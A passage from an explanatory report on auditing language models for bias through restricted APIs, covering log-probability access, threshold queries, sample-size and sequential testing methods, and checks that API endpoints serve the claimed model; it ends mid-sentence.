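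These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The informal wording of some tweets may also have contributed to the stereotypes, although Hofmann and colleagues tested noisy text and other dialects and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain them.

#### Working around the API

GPT-4 was available only through OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for just the five most likely tokens. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes the researchers' workaround. They restricted GPT-4 to their list of 37 adjectives using *logit bias*, a setting that raises or lowers the model's internal score for chosen tokens before it picks one. They then read the five highest probabilities and divided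 the remaining probability equally among the other 32 adjectives.

This was enough to find GPT-4's strongest associations but not to rank all 37, so GPT-4 is missing from the comparison with the historical surveys. It's also missing from the analysis of how well each model predicted the tweets themselves, because the API gave no probabilities for text the user supplied. CrowS-Pairs wouldn't have worked on GPT-4 either, since it needs those same probabilities.

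Five probabilities are far too few for a test that compares dozens of words, but the trial experiment compared only two outcomes, and logit bias could keep both among the top five. Its results therefore include GPT-4, with conviction rates of 49.8% and 35.3% and death-sentence rates of 10.5% and 6.2%.

The historical surveys used 84 adjectives, but Hofmann and colleagues kept only those that were a single token in every model they tested.

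### Which APIs return log probabilities

Access to log probabilities has become less dependable since then. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked which models from three major providers returned them:

| Model | Release | Log probabilities? | Most tokens listed per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
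| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| Claude, all models | – | No | – |

Anthropic has never offered log probabilities for Claude, and Google stopped offering them for its main Gemini models. OpenAI left them out of GPT-5 and restored them in a more limited form with GPT-5.2. This list ends in March 2026, so auditors should check the documentation for newer models. Auditors can run *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, and read every probability directly.

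Log probabilities also reveal less about a model that reasons before it answers. The reasoning often determines whether the model then writes "interview" or "reject", so the chosen word may have a probability close to 1. Another run could produce different reasoning and the opposite answer, also with a probability close to 1. Even with log probabilities, the auditor would have to run the model many times to find out how often it recommends an interview.

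### Estimating a hidden probability from answers

Repeated runs are also the obvious substitute when an API doesn't return log probabilities. The auditor sends the same input many times at a temperature of 1, which makes the model choose each token according to its unmodified probability, and counts the answers. To estimate a probability $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

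$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

calls. For a probability near 0.3 and a margin of 0.03, this is $3.84 \times 0.21 / 0.0009$, or about 900 calls. With log probabilities, one call would do.

Rare words require far more calls. If a trait has a probability of 0.001, estimating that probability to within 10% of its value takes about 384,000 calls, and matched guise probing would need that many for every tweet. The formula for $q(x)$ also fails when a sample is too small to include a trait, because the trait's estimated probability is then zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

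Auditors often need only an average, such as the average probability of "interview" across a pool of applicants. They can estimate it by sending 900 different résumés once each instead of one résumé 900 times. The margin of error is about the same, and the result applies to the whole pool. Auditors need to send each input many times mainly when the test depends on the exact probability for each input.

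#### Yes-or-no threshold answers

Logit bias offers a cheaper method when the model has only two possible answers. Lowering the internal score of "yes" by the right amount makes the model answer "yes" only if its original probability of "yes" was above a threshold $t$. The adjustment to the score is

$$b = -\log \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.7, $b$ is about −0.85. With the temperature at zero, a "yes" then means the hidden probability was at least 0.7, and a "no" means it was lower. An auditor can narrow down the probability for one input by trying thresholds of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Five such calls place the probability within 0.02, while repeated sampling takes about 900 calls to reach a margin of 0.03.

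Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show that an evaluator can estimate a model's calibration from only one threshold answer per input. They use different thresholds for different inputs and combine the answers with ground-truth labels, without working out any individual probability.

How much precision is lost by using threshold answers depends on the quantity being estimated. The loss is small for the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). With 1,000 inputs, threshold answers add less than 0.02 to its standard error. For *log loss*, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, the extra uncertainty can be large if the model makes many such mistakes. Plaud and colleagues reduce it by choosing more thresholds near 0 and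 1.

The loss from having only threshold answers is greatest for *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Based on the upper bounds, halving the estimate's typical error takes about 8 times as many inputs with full probabilities and 32 times as many with threshold answers. Simulations showed rates close to these for a well-calibrated model. It's unknown whether a better method could make threshold answers as efficient as full probabilities.

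Plaud and colleagues also tried the threshold method on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. With one call per question, it estimated calibration error about as accurately as recovering each probability with four or five calls. They then used the threshold answers to correct the models' overconfidence or underconfidence, and achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full probabilities.

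They did not test for bias, but the same trick could be useful in a bias audit. An auditor could set the threshold at 0.7, send each application once, and count how many from each group still pass. This would show whether a stricter cut-off opens a gap between the groups, and the counts would exactly match those from the hidden probabilities. An auditor could also use the trick to measure calibration by group through an API that returns only verdicts. But not all APIs offer logit bias, and the method works only for questions with two answers.

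#### Asking the model how confident it is

An auditor could also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, though the evidence on this is mixed. Hsiao had models judge the quality of summaries and found that, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence remained more reliable than log probabilities on more subjective questions. Plaud and colleagues found stated confidence much less accurate than threshold answers for estimating calibration error.

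Both results could be right, because Hsiao compared the scores with human ratings while Plaud and colleagues compared them with the model's own probabilities. Hsiao's best results also came from newer models and a prompt that warned against overconfidence and asked for arguments on both sides. Stated confidence has a more basic weakness as a measure of bias, because asking a model for a number is closer to asking for an explicit description than to testing its associations. GPT-4's explicit descriptions of Black people were favourable, but its associations with the dialect were not.

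### Whether an auditor needs the restricted tests

Some developers of auditing tools leave these tests out. Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, presents LangFair, a software toolkit that computes every metric from the model's output alone. Bouchard excludes probability-based and embedding-based metrics because their inputs are hard to get, and adds that earlier research found them less reliable than metrics based on the actual task.

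LangFair has users supply prompts from their own application rather than from a public benchmark. It then measures, for example, how often the replies are toxic, how often they pair a group with stereotyped words, and how much a reply changes when "he" becomes "she" in the prompt. Bouchard tried it on six combinations of model and prompt set, and the results varied substantially, which supports testing each application separately.

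However, the framework can miss stereotyping and unequal treatment in generated text, because it treats them as risks only if the prompts mention a protected attribute. None of the prompts in the main matched guise experiments mentioned race, but the dialect still affected the results. Names can have the same effect. An auditor who uses LangFair should therefore not assume that prompts without words such as "Black" or "woman" are safe.

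The text-based metrics also rely on other software. LangFair's toxicity scores come from a separate classifier, and Bouchard gives Perspective API as an example. The moderation audits showed that such classifiers can have biases of their own, so a gap in toxicity scores may come from the classifier rather than the model.

Unlike LangFair, *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) includes all three families. The software library has 33 bias metrics, each labeled with the access and data it needs. Before running a test, the library checks these requirements against the model, so an auditor finds out at once, for example, that a hosted API can't support WEAT. It also has 14 checks for problems in the test data or in a classifier used for scoring, and these run without querying the model.

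#### Do the benchmarks predict bias in use?

Restricting a test is a loss only if its results reflect how the model behaves in use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked this for gender and occupation in *Bias in Language Models*. For their standard test, adapted from the BIG-bench benchmark collection, they gave nine models the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female.

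They then gave the models three tasks that were more realistic and involved people in the same occupations: writing a bedtime story, inventing a typical user of a product, and writing an exercise for someone learning English. They computed three measures of gender bias for both the standard test and the realistic tasks.

Scores on the standard test did not significantly correlate with scores on the realistic ones. The model that looked least biased on the standard test was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on a realistic task. The realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories could still write unbalanced language exercises.

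With only nine models, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. It also covered only one kind of bias, and Lum and colleagues did not validate their realistic tasks against actual use. They did not test BBQ, but they doubt its realism too, since few people ask a chatbot to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at math. Google and Anthropic have presented lower BBQ scores as an improvement in their models. On this evidence, a lower score shows that a model does better on BBQ, but not necessarily that it is less biased in a task such as hiring, which would have to be tested directly.

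An auditor with an ordinary API can do that, so being unable to run the other tests is less of a loss than it may seem. Probabilities are still valuable on the real task, where they can reveal a slight bias with far fewer queries. Embeddings matter most when the product itself uses them to rank or match people.

### Standard tests and the access they need

In this table, an ordinary API is one that returns a verdict or text and nothing else.

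| Test | Minimum output needed | Other data needed | Is an ordinary API enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap, impact ratio | Verdict | Each person's group | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Verdict | Group and ground-truth labels | Yes, with labels |
| Calibration by group | Score or probability | Group and ground-truth labels | No, unless it offers logit bias and the question has two answers |
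| AUC gap | Score or probability | Group and ground-truth labels | No |
| New York City bias audit | Past verdicts or scores | Employers' records with sex and race | No; it normally requires records and no queries |
| Paired test | Verdict, rating or text | Inputs that differ only in the signal | Yes |
| BBQ | Choice among three answers | The BBQ questions | Yes |
| LangFair's text metrics | Text | Prompts from the application; a classifier for some metrics | Yes |
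| Matched guise probing | Probabilities of chosen words | Texts in two dialects | No; the top five probabilities are enough for two outcomes if the API offers logit bias |
| CrowS-Pairs | Probabilities of words the auditor supplies | The sentence pairs | No |
| WEAT | Embeddings | Four word lists | No; a separate embedding endpoint allows a test of that model only |

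## How many queries a bias finding needs

An ordinary API is enough for most tests of how a model treats different groups, but a small audit may be inconclusive. For example, an audit with 1,000 résumés for each sex and pass rates of 42% and 38% cannot rule out either equal treatment or a gap above five points. More queries would give a clearer answer, and the auditor can estimate beforehand how many to send.

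### Sample size for comparing two rates

Suppose a model passes 30% of group A and 25% of group B, and an auditor sends $n$ résumés from each group, once each. The measured gap will vary by chance from one audit to the next, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

An ordinary test at the 5% level reports a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If a model has no gap, the test will therefore wrongly report one in 5% of audits. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real gap.

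If the true gap $d$ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short of the cut-off about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because a normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of the time. This means $d = 2.80 \times \mathrm{SE}$, and solving for $n$ gives

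$$n = \frac{2.80^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{d^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.21+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

The auditor needs about 1,250 queries per group, or 2,500 in total. If the rates were 30% and 27.5%, the auditor would need about 5,100 per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of queries because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Low selection rates make an impact ratio much harder to measure. A model that selects 3% of one group and 2.5% of another has the same ratio, about 0.83, as one that selects 30% and 25%, but detecting the smaller difference takes about 16,800 queries per group.

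*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to audits that tolerate a small gap. The auditor replaces $d$ with the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. If the tolerance is five points and the model passes 30% of one group and 24% of the other, the gap is six points and the distance is one point. The auditor then needs about 30,800 queries per group to show that the model exceeds the tolerance.

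Comparing error rates between groups usually takes a larger sample than comparing selection rates. Singh and colleagues worked through an example with a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. Detecting a 9-point gap in selection rates (demographic parity) between white and Black people took 855 people in total, while detecting an 11-point gap in true-positive rates took 1,379. The second test took more people despite the larger gap because only people who actually have high incomes count towards a true-positive rate.

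### Small groups, many comparisons and random outputs

An auditor who writes the inputs can make the groups the same size, which is close to the most efficient split when their selection rates are similar. An auditor who samples from real records may not have that choice. If group B makes up 7% of the records, detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 25% requires a random sample of about 9,100 people, compared with 2,500 when the groups are equal in size.

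Some groups are too small for any reasonable test. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, divides its patients into 78 subgroups with a median size of 308. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30 people. With selection rates near 30%, a comparison of two groups of 308 would reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more, and a comparison of two groups of 30 would reliably detect only gaps of roughly 30 points or more.

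Auditing several protected attributes together multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes and six racial groups make 12 combinations, so 1,250 queries for each would total 15,000. Comparing one group with each of the other 11 also takes 11 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 43%. Because the tests share a group, the real figure is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

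A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Each group then needs about 2,150 queries, and the whole audit about 25,800. Cen and Alur point out that the same problem affects repeated audits over time, especially when the number of audits is not known in advance or when the results of one audit determine whether to run another.

The sample-size formula already accounts for randomness in the model's outputs, as long as the auditor sends each résumé once. Repeating queries is usually less efficient than sending more résumés. Suppose the variance of the model's verdicts is 0.21, of which 0.15 comes from differences between résumés and 0.06 from randomness between runs. Sending each résumé five times reduces the total to 0.15 + 0.06/5 = 0.162. The auditor would need 23% fewer résumés but nearly four times as many queries. Repeats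 make more sense when suitable résumés are scarce. Randomness does more harm in a paired test, whose main advantage is cancelling out the differences between résumés.

Even a model that gives the same answer every time may behave slightly differently on other hardware or software. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models with different numerical settings and checked whether they still passed a fairness test with a limit of five points. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit changed, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. Five of the six changes were in small models for tabular data, so this is weak evidence about large language models. Still, it is another reason to collect enough data for the interval to exclude the limit.

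### Rate limits and prices

The table converts these sample sizes into time and cost, using the limit of one query per second that Perspective API imposed, the pace of 150 queries per three hours that Wang and colleagues kept to on chatbot websites, and an assumed price of one cent per query.

| Audit | Queries | Time at one per second | Time at 150 per three hours | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
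| 30% against 25%, two groups | 2,500 | 42 minutes | 2 days | $25 |
| 30% against 27.5%, two groups | 10,300 | 3 hours | 9 days | $103 |
| 30% against 25%, 12 groups, corrected | 25,800 | 7 hours | 22 days | $258 |
| Six-point gap against a five-point limit, two groups | 61,600 | 17 hours | 51 days | $616 |

A university or newspaper could afford any of these through an API. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when an audit covers many models, topics and languages, or when the auditor has to repeat it after every update. Tonneau and colleagues' audit of demographic signals made 14.8 million requests, which would cost $148,000 at this price. The provider can run the same tests on its own model without rate limits or API fees.

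Judging the answers can take longer than getting them. If a person needs one minute to assess each reply, 2,500 replies take 42 hours. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), developers often test only 10 to 50 cases for this reason, and choose new ones as they go. By the formula above, a test of 50 cases split between two groups would reliably detect only a gap of more than 30 points.

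### What the audit assumes before it starts

Many audits with a limited budget will end without clear evidence either way. Cen and Alur argue that the choice of *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, then determines whether the model passes.

Let $g$ be the model's gap minus the largest gap the audit allows, so the model complies if $g \le 0$. The auditor can start from either assumption:

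- **Presumption of compliance.** The null hypothesis is $g \le 0$. The model passes unless the auditor can show that the gap is too large.
- **Presumption of non-compliance.** The null hypothesis is $g > 0$. The model fails unless the provider can show that the gap is small enough.

If the limit were five points, the audit with pass rates of 42% and 38% could not establish whether the gap is above or below it, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. The model would therefore pass under the presumption of compliance and fail under the presumption of non-compliance.

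The presumption also affects a provider's incentive to cooperate. If the auditor has to prove a violation, the provider is better off supplying as little evidence as possible. Cen and Alur see this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which calls for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a tool complies, employers have the same reason to withhold data. And if the tool does comply, more data will not normally produce a significant result, because a test can't confirm a null hypothesis.

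Reversing the presumption, so that providers must prove compliance, would give them a reason to be open but could be hard on those with few users or little data. A provider whose model passes 40% of each group would need about 1,500 queries per group for an 80% chance of proving that the gap in pass rates is below five points. If the true gap were four points, the provider would need over 37,000 queries per group and might fail the audit despite complying.

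A false alarm mainly hurts the provider, which may have to defend or withdraw a fair model, while a miss mainly hurts the people the model treats unfairly. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, an audit has a one-in-five chance of missing the gap it was designed to detect, so these settings protect the provider better than the public. For an audit designed to detect a difference between rates of 30% and 25%, reducing the chance of a miss to 5% would take about 2,070 queries per group instead of 1,250. A regulator should set the burden of proof and the error rates before the audit, because they are partly decisions about whom to protect.

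In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues object that a verdict depends heavily on the chosen limit, and that the range of plausible gaps is often more informative. They would report the range first and find a violation only if the whole range lies above the legal limit. Reporting the range reveals near misses that a bare "pass" would hide, but the rule effectively presumes compliance, so a wide range still benefits the provider.

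### Checking the results before the audit is finished

An auditor who tries to save queries by checking the results after every hundred and stopping once the difference is significant will get too many false alarms with an ordinary test, because each check gives a fair model another chance to look unfair.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial before it ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, shows how the probability of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks, each at the 5% level:

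| Number of checks | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

An auditor who kept checking forever would eventually find bias even in a fair model. Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, five checks need a significance level of 1.58% each, and ten need 1.06%. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial, the difference between two drug combinations was significant at the 5% level on the last of five checks but not at the 1.58% level, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

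*Anytime-valid* methods let the auditor check the results after every answer and stop at any point. They treat the audit as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with $1 and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis were true. If it is true, the auditor's expected wealth never rises above $1, and the probability that their actual wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as their wealth reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

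Suppose a provider claims that its model answers at least 90% of questions correctly for speakers of a particular dialect, and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. If 6 of the first 20 answers are wrong, the auditor has $3^6 \times (7/9)^{14}$, or about $21.60, and can stop.

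Zhou and colleagues use bets like these to search for groups that a model serves badly. The auditor can choose each new case based on earlier answers, and their experiments sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. The method looks for failures and does not estimate the average gap. A model that passes may still have a weakness that the search missed, unless the auditor's strategy is strong enough to find every failure eventually.

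Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the same idea to differences between groups, so that an auditor can monitor a deployed model continuously. The savings from early stopping will vary from case to case. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, report average savings that often exceed 25%, but for surveys of people rather than audits of models. They also suggest waiting until the estimate is precise as well as significant, because an audit that stops at the first significant result may give only a rough estimate of the size of the gap.

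### A sequential test with a limit of five points

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test that can stop early with either a pass or a fail. After each answer, it compares how well two explanations fit the data so far:

$$\Lambda = \log \frac{\text{best fit with a gap above 5 points}}{\text{best fit with a gap of 5 points or less}}$$

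The model fails if $\Lambda$ reaches 2.77, which means a gap above the limit fits the data 16 times better than a gap within it. It passes if $\Lambda$ falls to −1.56, where a gap within the limit fits nearly five times better. Otherwise, the auditor sends another query, up to 4,000. If $\Lambda$ has reached neither boundary by then, the result is inconclusive.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using two census datasets and comparing men with women. They ran each audit 20 times with the records in a different order. The table shows four of the audits, in which the auditor saw only the models' verdicts.

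| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| California, true-positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, true-positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

The test reaches a conclusion quickly when the gap is far above the limit, but often reaches none when the gap is closer to the limit. An ordinary test that used all the available queries, up to 4,000, was right in 95% to 100% of runs in every case.

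Comparing 191 queries with 4,000 exaggerates how many queries the sequential test saves for the 17-point gap. By the sample-size formula, an ordinary test would have had 80% power with about 530 queries, split equally between men and women, even at the least favourable selection rates. But to choose that number, an auditor would have had to know the size of the gap beforehand. The sequential test's main advantage is that it adapts to the gap without requiring that knowledge.

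The boundaries also have no exact guarantee about error rates, unlike the betting methods. In one audit, the test wrongly failed a California model in 2 of 20 runs, although the model's true-positive rates differed by less than one point.

The more detailed outputs available with grey-box access sometimes reduced the number of queries, but not for every measure. For the 9.2-point gap in California, the average fell from 2,349 queries with verdicts to 708 with *logits*, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. However, the logit test compared the groups' average logits, which is a different quantity from the gap in verdicts. For the true-positive rate in California, scores reduced the average from 2,711 to 1,060, while logits left most audits inconclusive.

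### Choosing the most informative queries

The sequential test takes the inputs in random order. *Active* auditing uses the answers so far to choose which input to send next. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method of this kind, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), to estimate the AUC gap of a model that returns scores. It works as follows:

1. The auditor starts with a large pool of texts, each with a ground-truth label and a group, and sends the API one text from every combination of label and group.
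2. On a separate computer, the auditor trains *surrogate models*, which are small language models whose scores have to match the API's answers so far to within 0.01. Many different surrogates could meet this condition, because they are free to disagree about texts the auditor has not sent.
3. Among the surrogates that match, BAFA looks for the one with the largest AUC gap and the one with the smallest. These two gaps are the upper and lower bounds on the real model's gap.
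4. Both surrogates score every remaining text. BAFA sends the API the 16 texts on which they disagree most, with an adjustment to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool.
5. The new answers rule out some of the surrogates, which should bring the bounds closer together. BAFA repeats the process until the bounds are close enough, then takes the midpoint as its estimate.

Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with *stratified sampling*, which picks texts at random but keeps the groups and labels in proportion. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

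| Audit | Target error in the AUC gap | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, toxicity | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments, toxicity | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Bias in Bios, occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Bias in Bios, occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries was 41-fold, but it was measured on a toxicity model that the researchers had deliberately biased by training it on wrong labels, mostly for comments about Black people. This training gave the model an AUC gap of about 0.14. The figure for stratified sampling is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

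Most of the reduction in queries came from the surrogates, not from the choice of queries. When Hartmann and colleagues kept the surrogates but picked the texts by stratified sampling, the number of queries fell from 5,956 to 457. Active selection then reduced it to 144.

The other audit is more realistic. It compared how GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, identified men's and women's occupations from short biographies. BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries as stratified sampling to reach an error of 0.02, but it was less accurate for roughly the first 100 queries. Meeting the looser target of 0.05 means little here, because the true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045 and a guess of zero would have met the target without any queries.

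It's also harder to know when to stop querying a real model. The researchers could count the queries needed because they had already calculated the true gap from the whole pool. A real auditor would have to rely on the bounds, which contained the true gap in only 33% to 37% of rounds for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with more than 95% for the toxicity model. The misses were usually only about 0.01, but that is large when the gap itself may be 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between the small surrogates and the much larger commercial model, and advise against treating the bounds as a guarantee.

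BAFA reduces the number of queries but still needs the label and group of every text in the pool. One full run of roughly 1,200 queries also takes about four to six hours on a graphics processor. At one query per second, an auditor could send all 5,956 queries for the stratified sample in under two hours. BAFA is therefore most useful when queries are expensive or the rate limit is strict, and when a suitable labeled dataset already exists.

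## Whether the API serves the model that people use

All remote audits assume that the endpoint behaves like the system that affects people. Sample-size formulas assume this too, so if the endpoint behaves differently, sending more queries only gives a more precise estimate for the wrong system.

An auditor who unknowingly tests the wrong model can report a bias in the wrong direction. In the hiring audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0.

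### Silent updates

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, which researchers call *drift*. The best-known early evidence is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models on the same tasks. GPT-4 was much less accurate in June than in March at judging whether numbers such as 19997 were prime. This task did not measure bias, but a bias audit of the March version would have described a model that many people were no longer using by June.

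Providers now typically offer *pinned* versions, which are supposed to keep serving the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that users have no practical way to verify this. It also isn't always obvious which versions are pinned. Only two of the six API identifiers that Wang and colleagues used contained a date. An undated name can still refer to a fixed model, so the auditor has to read the provider's documentation and trust it.

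Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to monitor an endpoint. They send it the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider's computers process each request together with other people's. The researchers therefore repeat the request several times and average the log probability of each token. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average for token $i$ on one date and $\bar{b}_i$ is the average on another, the measured change across $n$ tokens is

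$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i-\bar{b}_i\right|$$

To see whether $S$ is larger than ordinary variation would produce, they shuffle the replies between the two dates many times and recalculate it.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Some copies had a little extra training, and others had random noise added or some weights removed. The method could detect a single step of extra training, and its AUC for telling altered models from the originals was 0.915. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

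Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, and none on the other 160. The provider Fireworks had the highest rate, about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be a 12% chance of a change during a 22-day audit. If the law treated the audit as valid for a year, there would be an 89% chance of a change within that year, which would make the audit out of date.

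The method can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in its instructions or the hardware. It also doesn't show whether the model now treats any group differently, but an auditor can use it to decide when to repeat the audit.

It also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the model can change which token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and the researchers have demonstrated it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

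### Endpoints that run a different or compressed model

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models. A company can cut its costs by *quantizing* a model (storing its weights with less precision) or answering some requests with a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the name on the endpoint.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether an endpoint's replies could have come from the model it claims to serve:

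1. The auditor runs a reference copy of the model, such as the weights that Meta published for its Llama models.
2. The auditor sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the reference and the endpoint, about ten times each, with the temperature at 1 so that the replies vary.
3. For each prompt, the auditor compares pairs of replies and counts the positions at which they match.
4. The auditor calculates how far apart the two sets of replies are, and how often a distance that large would arise if both sets came from the reference.

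The distance is

$$D = s_{RR} + s_{EE} - 2s_{RE}$$

where $s_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two reference replies, $s_{EE}$ is the average between two endpoint replies, and $s_{RE}$ is the average between one of each. If the endpoint runs the reference model, all three averages should be about the same, and $D$ will be close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 16, and one of each at 11. The distance is then 12 + 16 − 22 = 6.

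In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They accepted either of two common levels of precision as faithful, but 11 endpoints still differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. When asked to continue a text about a book of horror-film interviews, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while Meta's version varied. Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5-turbo, a different company's model, is.

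A failed test does not show that the company used a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances even for Together AI, which Liang co-founded and which had passed every test by Gao and colleagues. The paper attributes such results to differences in the software that runs the model. It also finds that the test had almost no power when only a fifth of the replies came from another model.

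#### Resold access to proprietary models

Nobody outside the provider has the weights of a proprietary model such as GPT-5, so the reference has to be the provider's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where the official APIs are unavailable, against this reference. It tested three of the 17 resellers it identified, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

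They started with *fingerprinting*, which means sending an endpoint chosen questions and finding the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. For example, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

They also ran Gao's test on 66 comparisons, and in 40 of them it rejected the claim that the reseller and the official API gave the same replies. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly rejected an endpoint that served the advertised model 4.7% of the time. At that rate, 66 comparisons would have produced about three rejections if the reseller had served the same models as the official API. The test also missed 18.7% of the substitutions in that trial.

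An endpoint could pass an identity check and still behave abnormally. The fingerprints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. A bias audit run through one of these endpoints could misrepresent Google's model just as badly.

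#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest companies also differ in how they serve the same model. They choose different default temperatures, add their own standing instructions or discourage the model from repeating itself, often without documenting it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted two earlier tests, Gao's and a similar one, to tolerate these differences. They found that neither test could then detect an endpoint that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

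Their own test runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each reply is to it. For a reply of $L$ tokens, the score is

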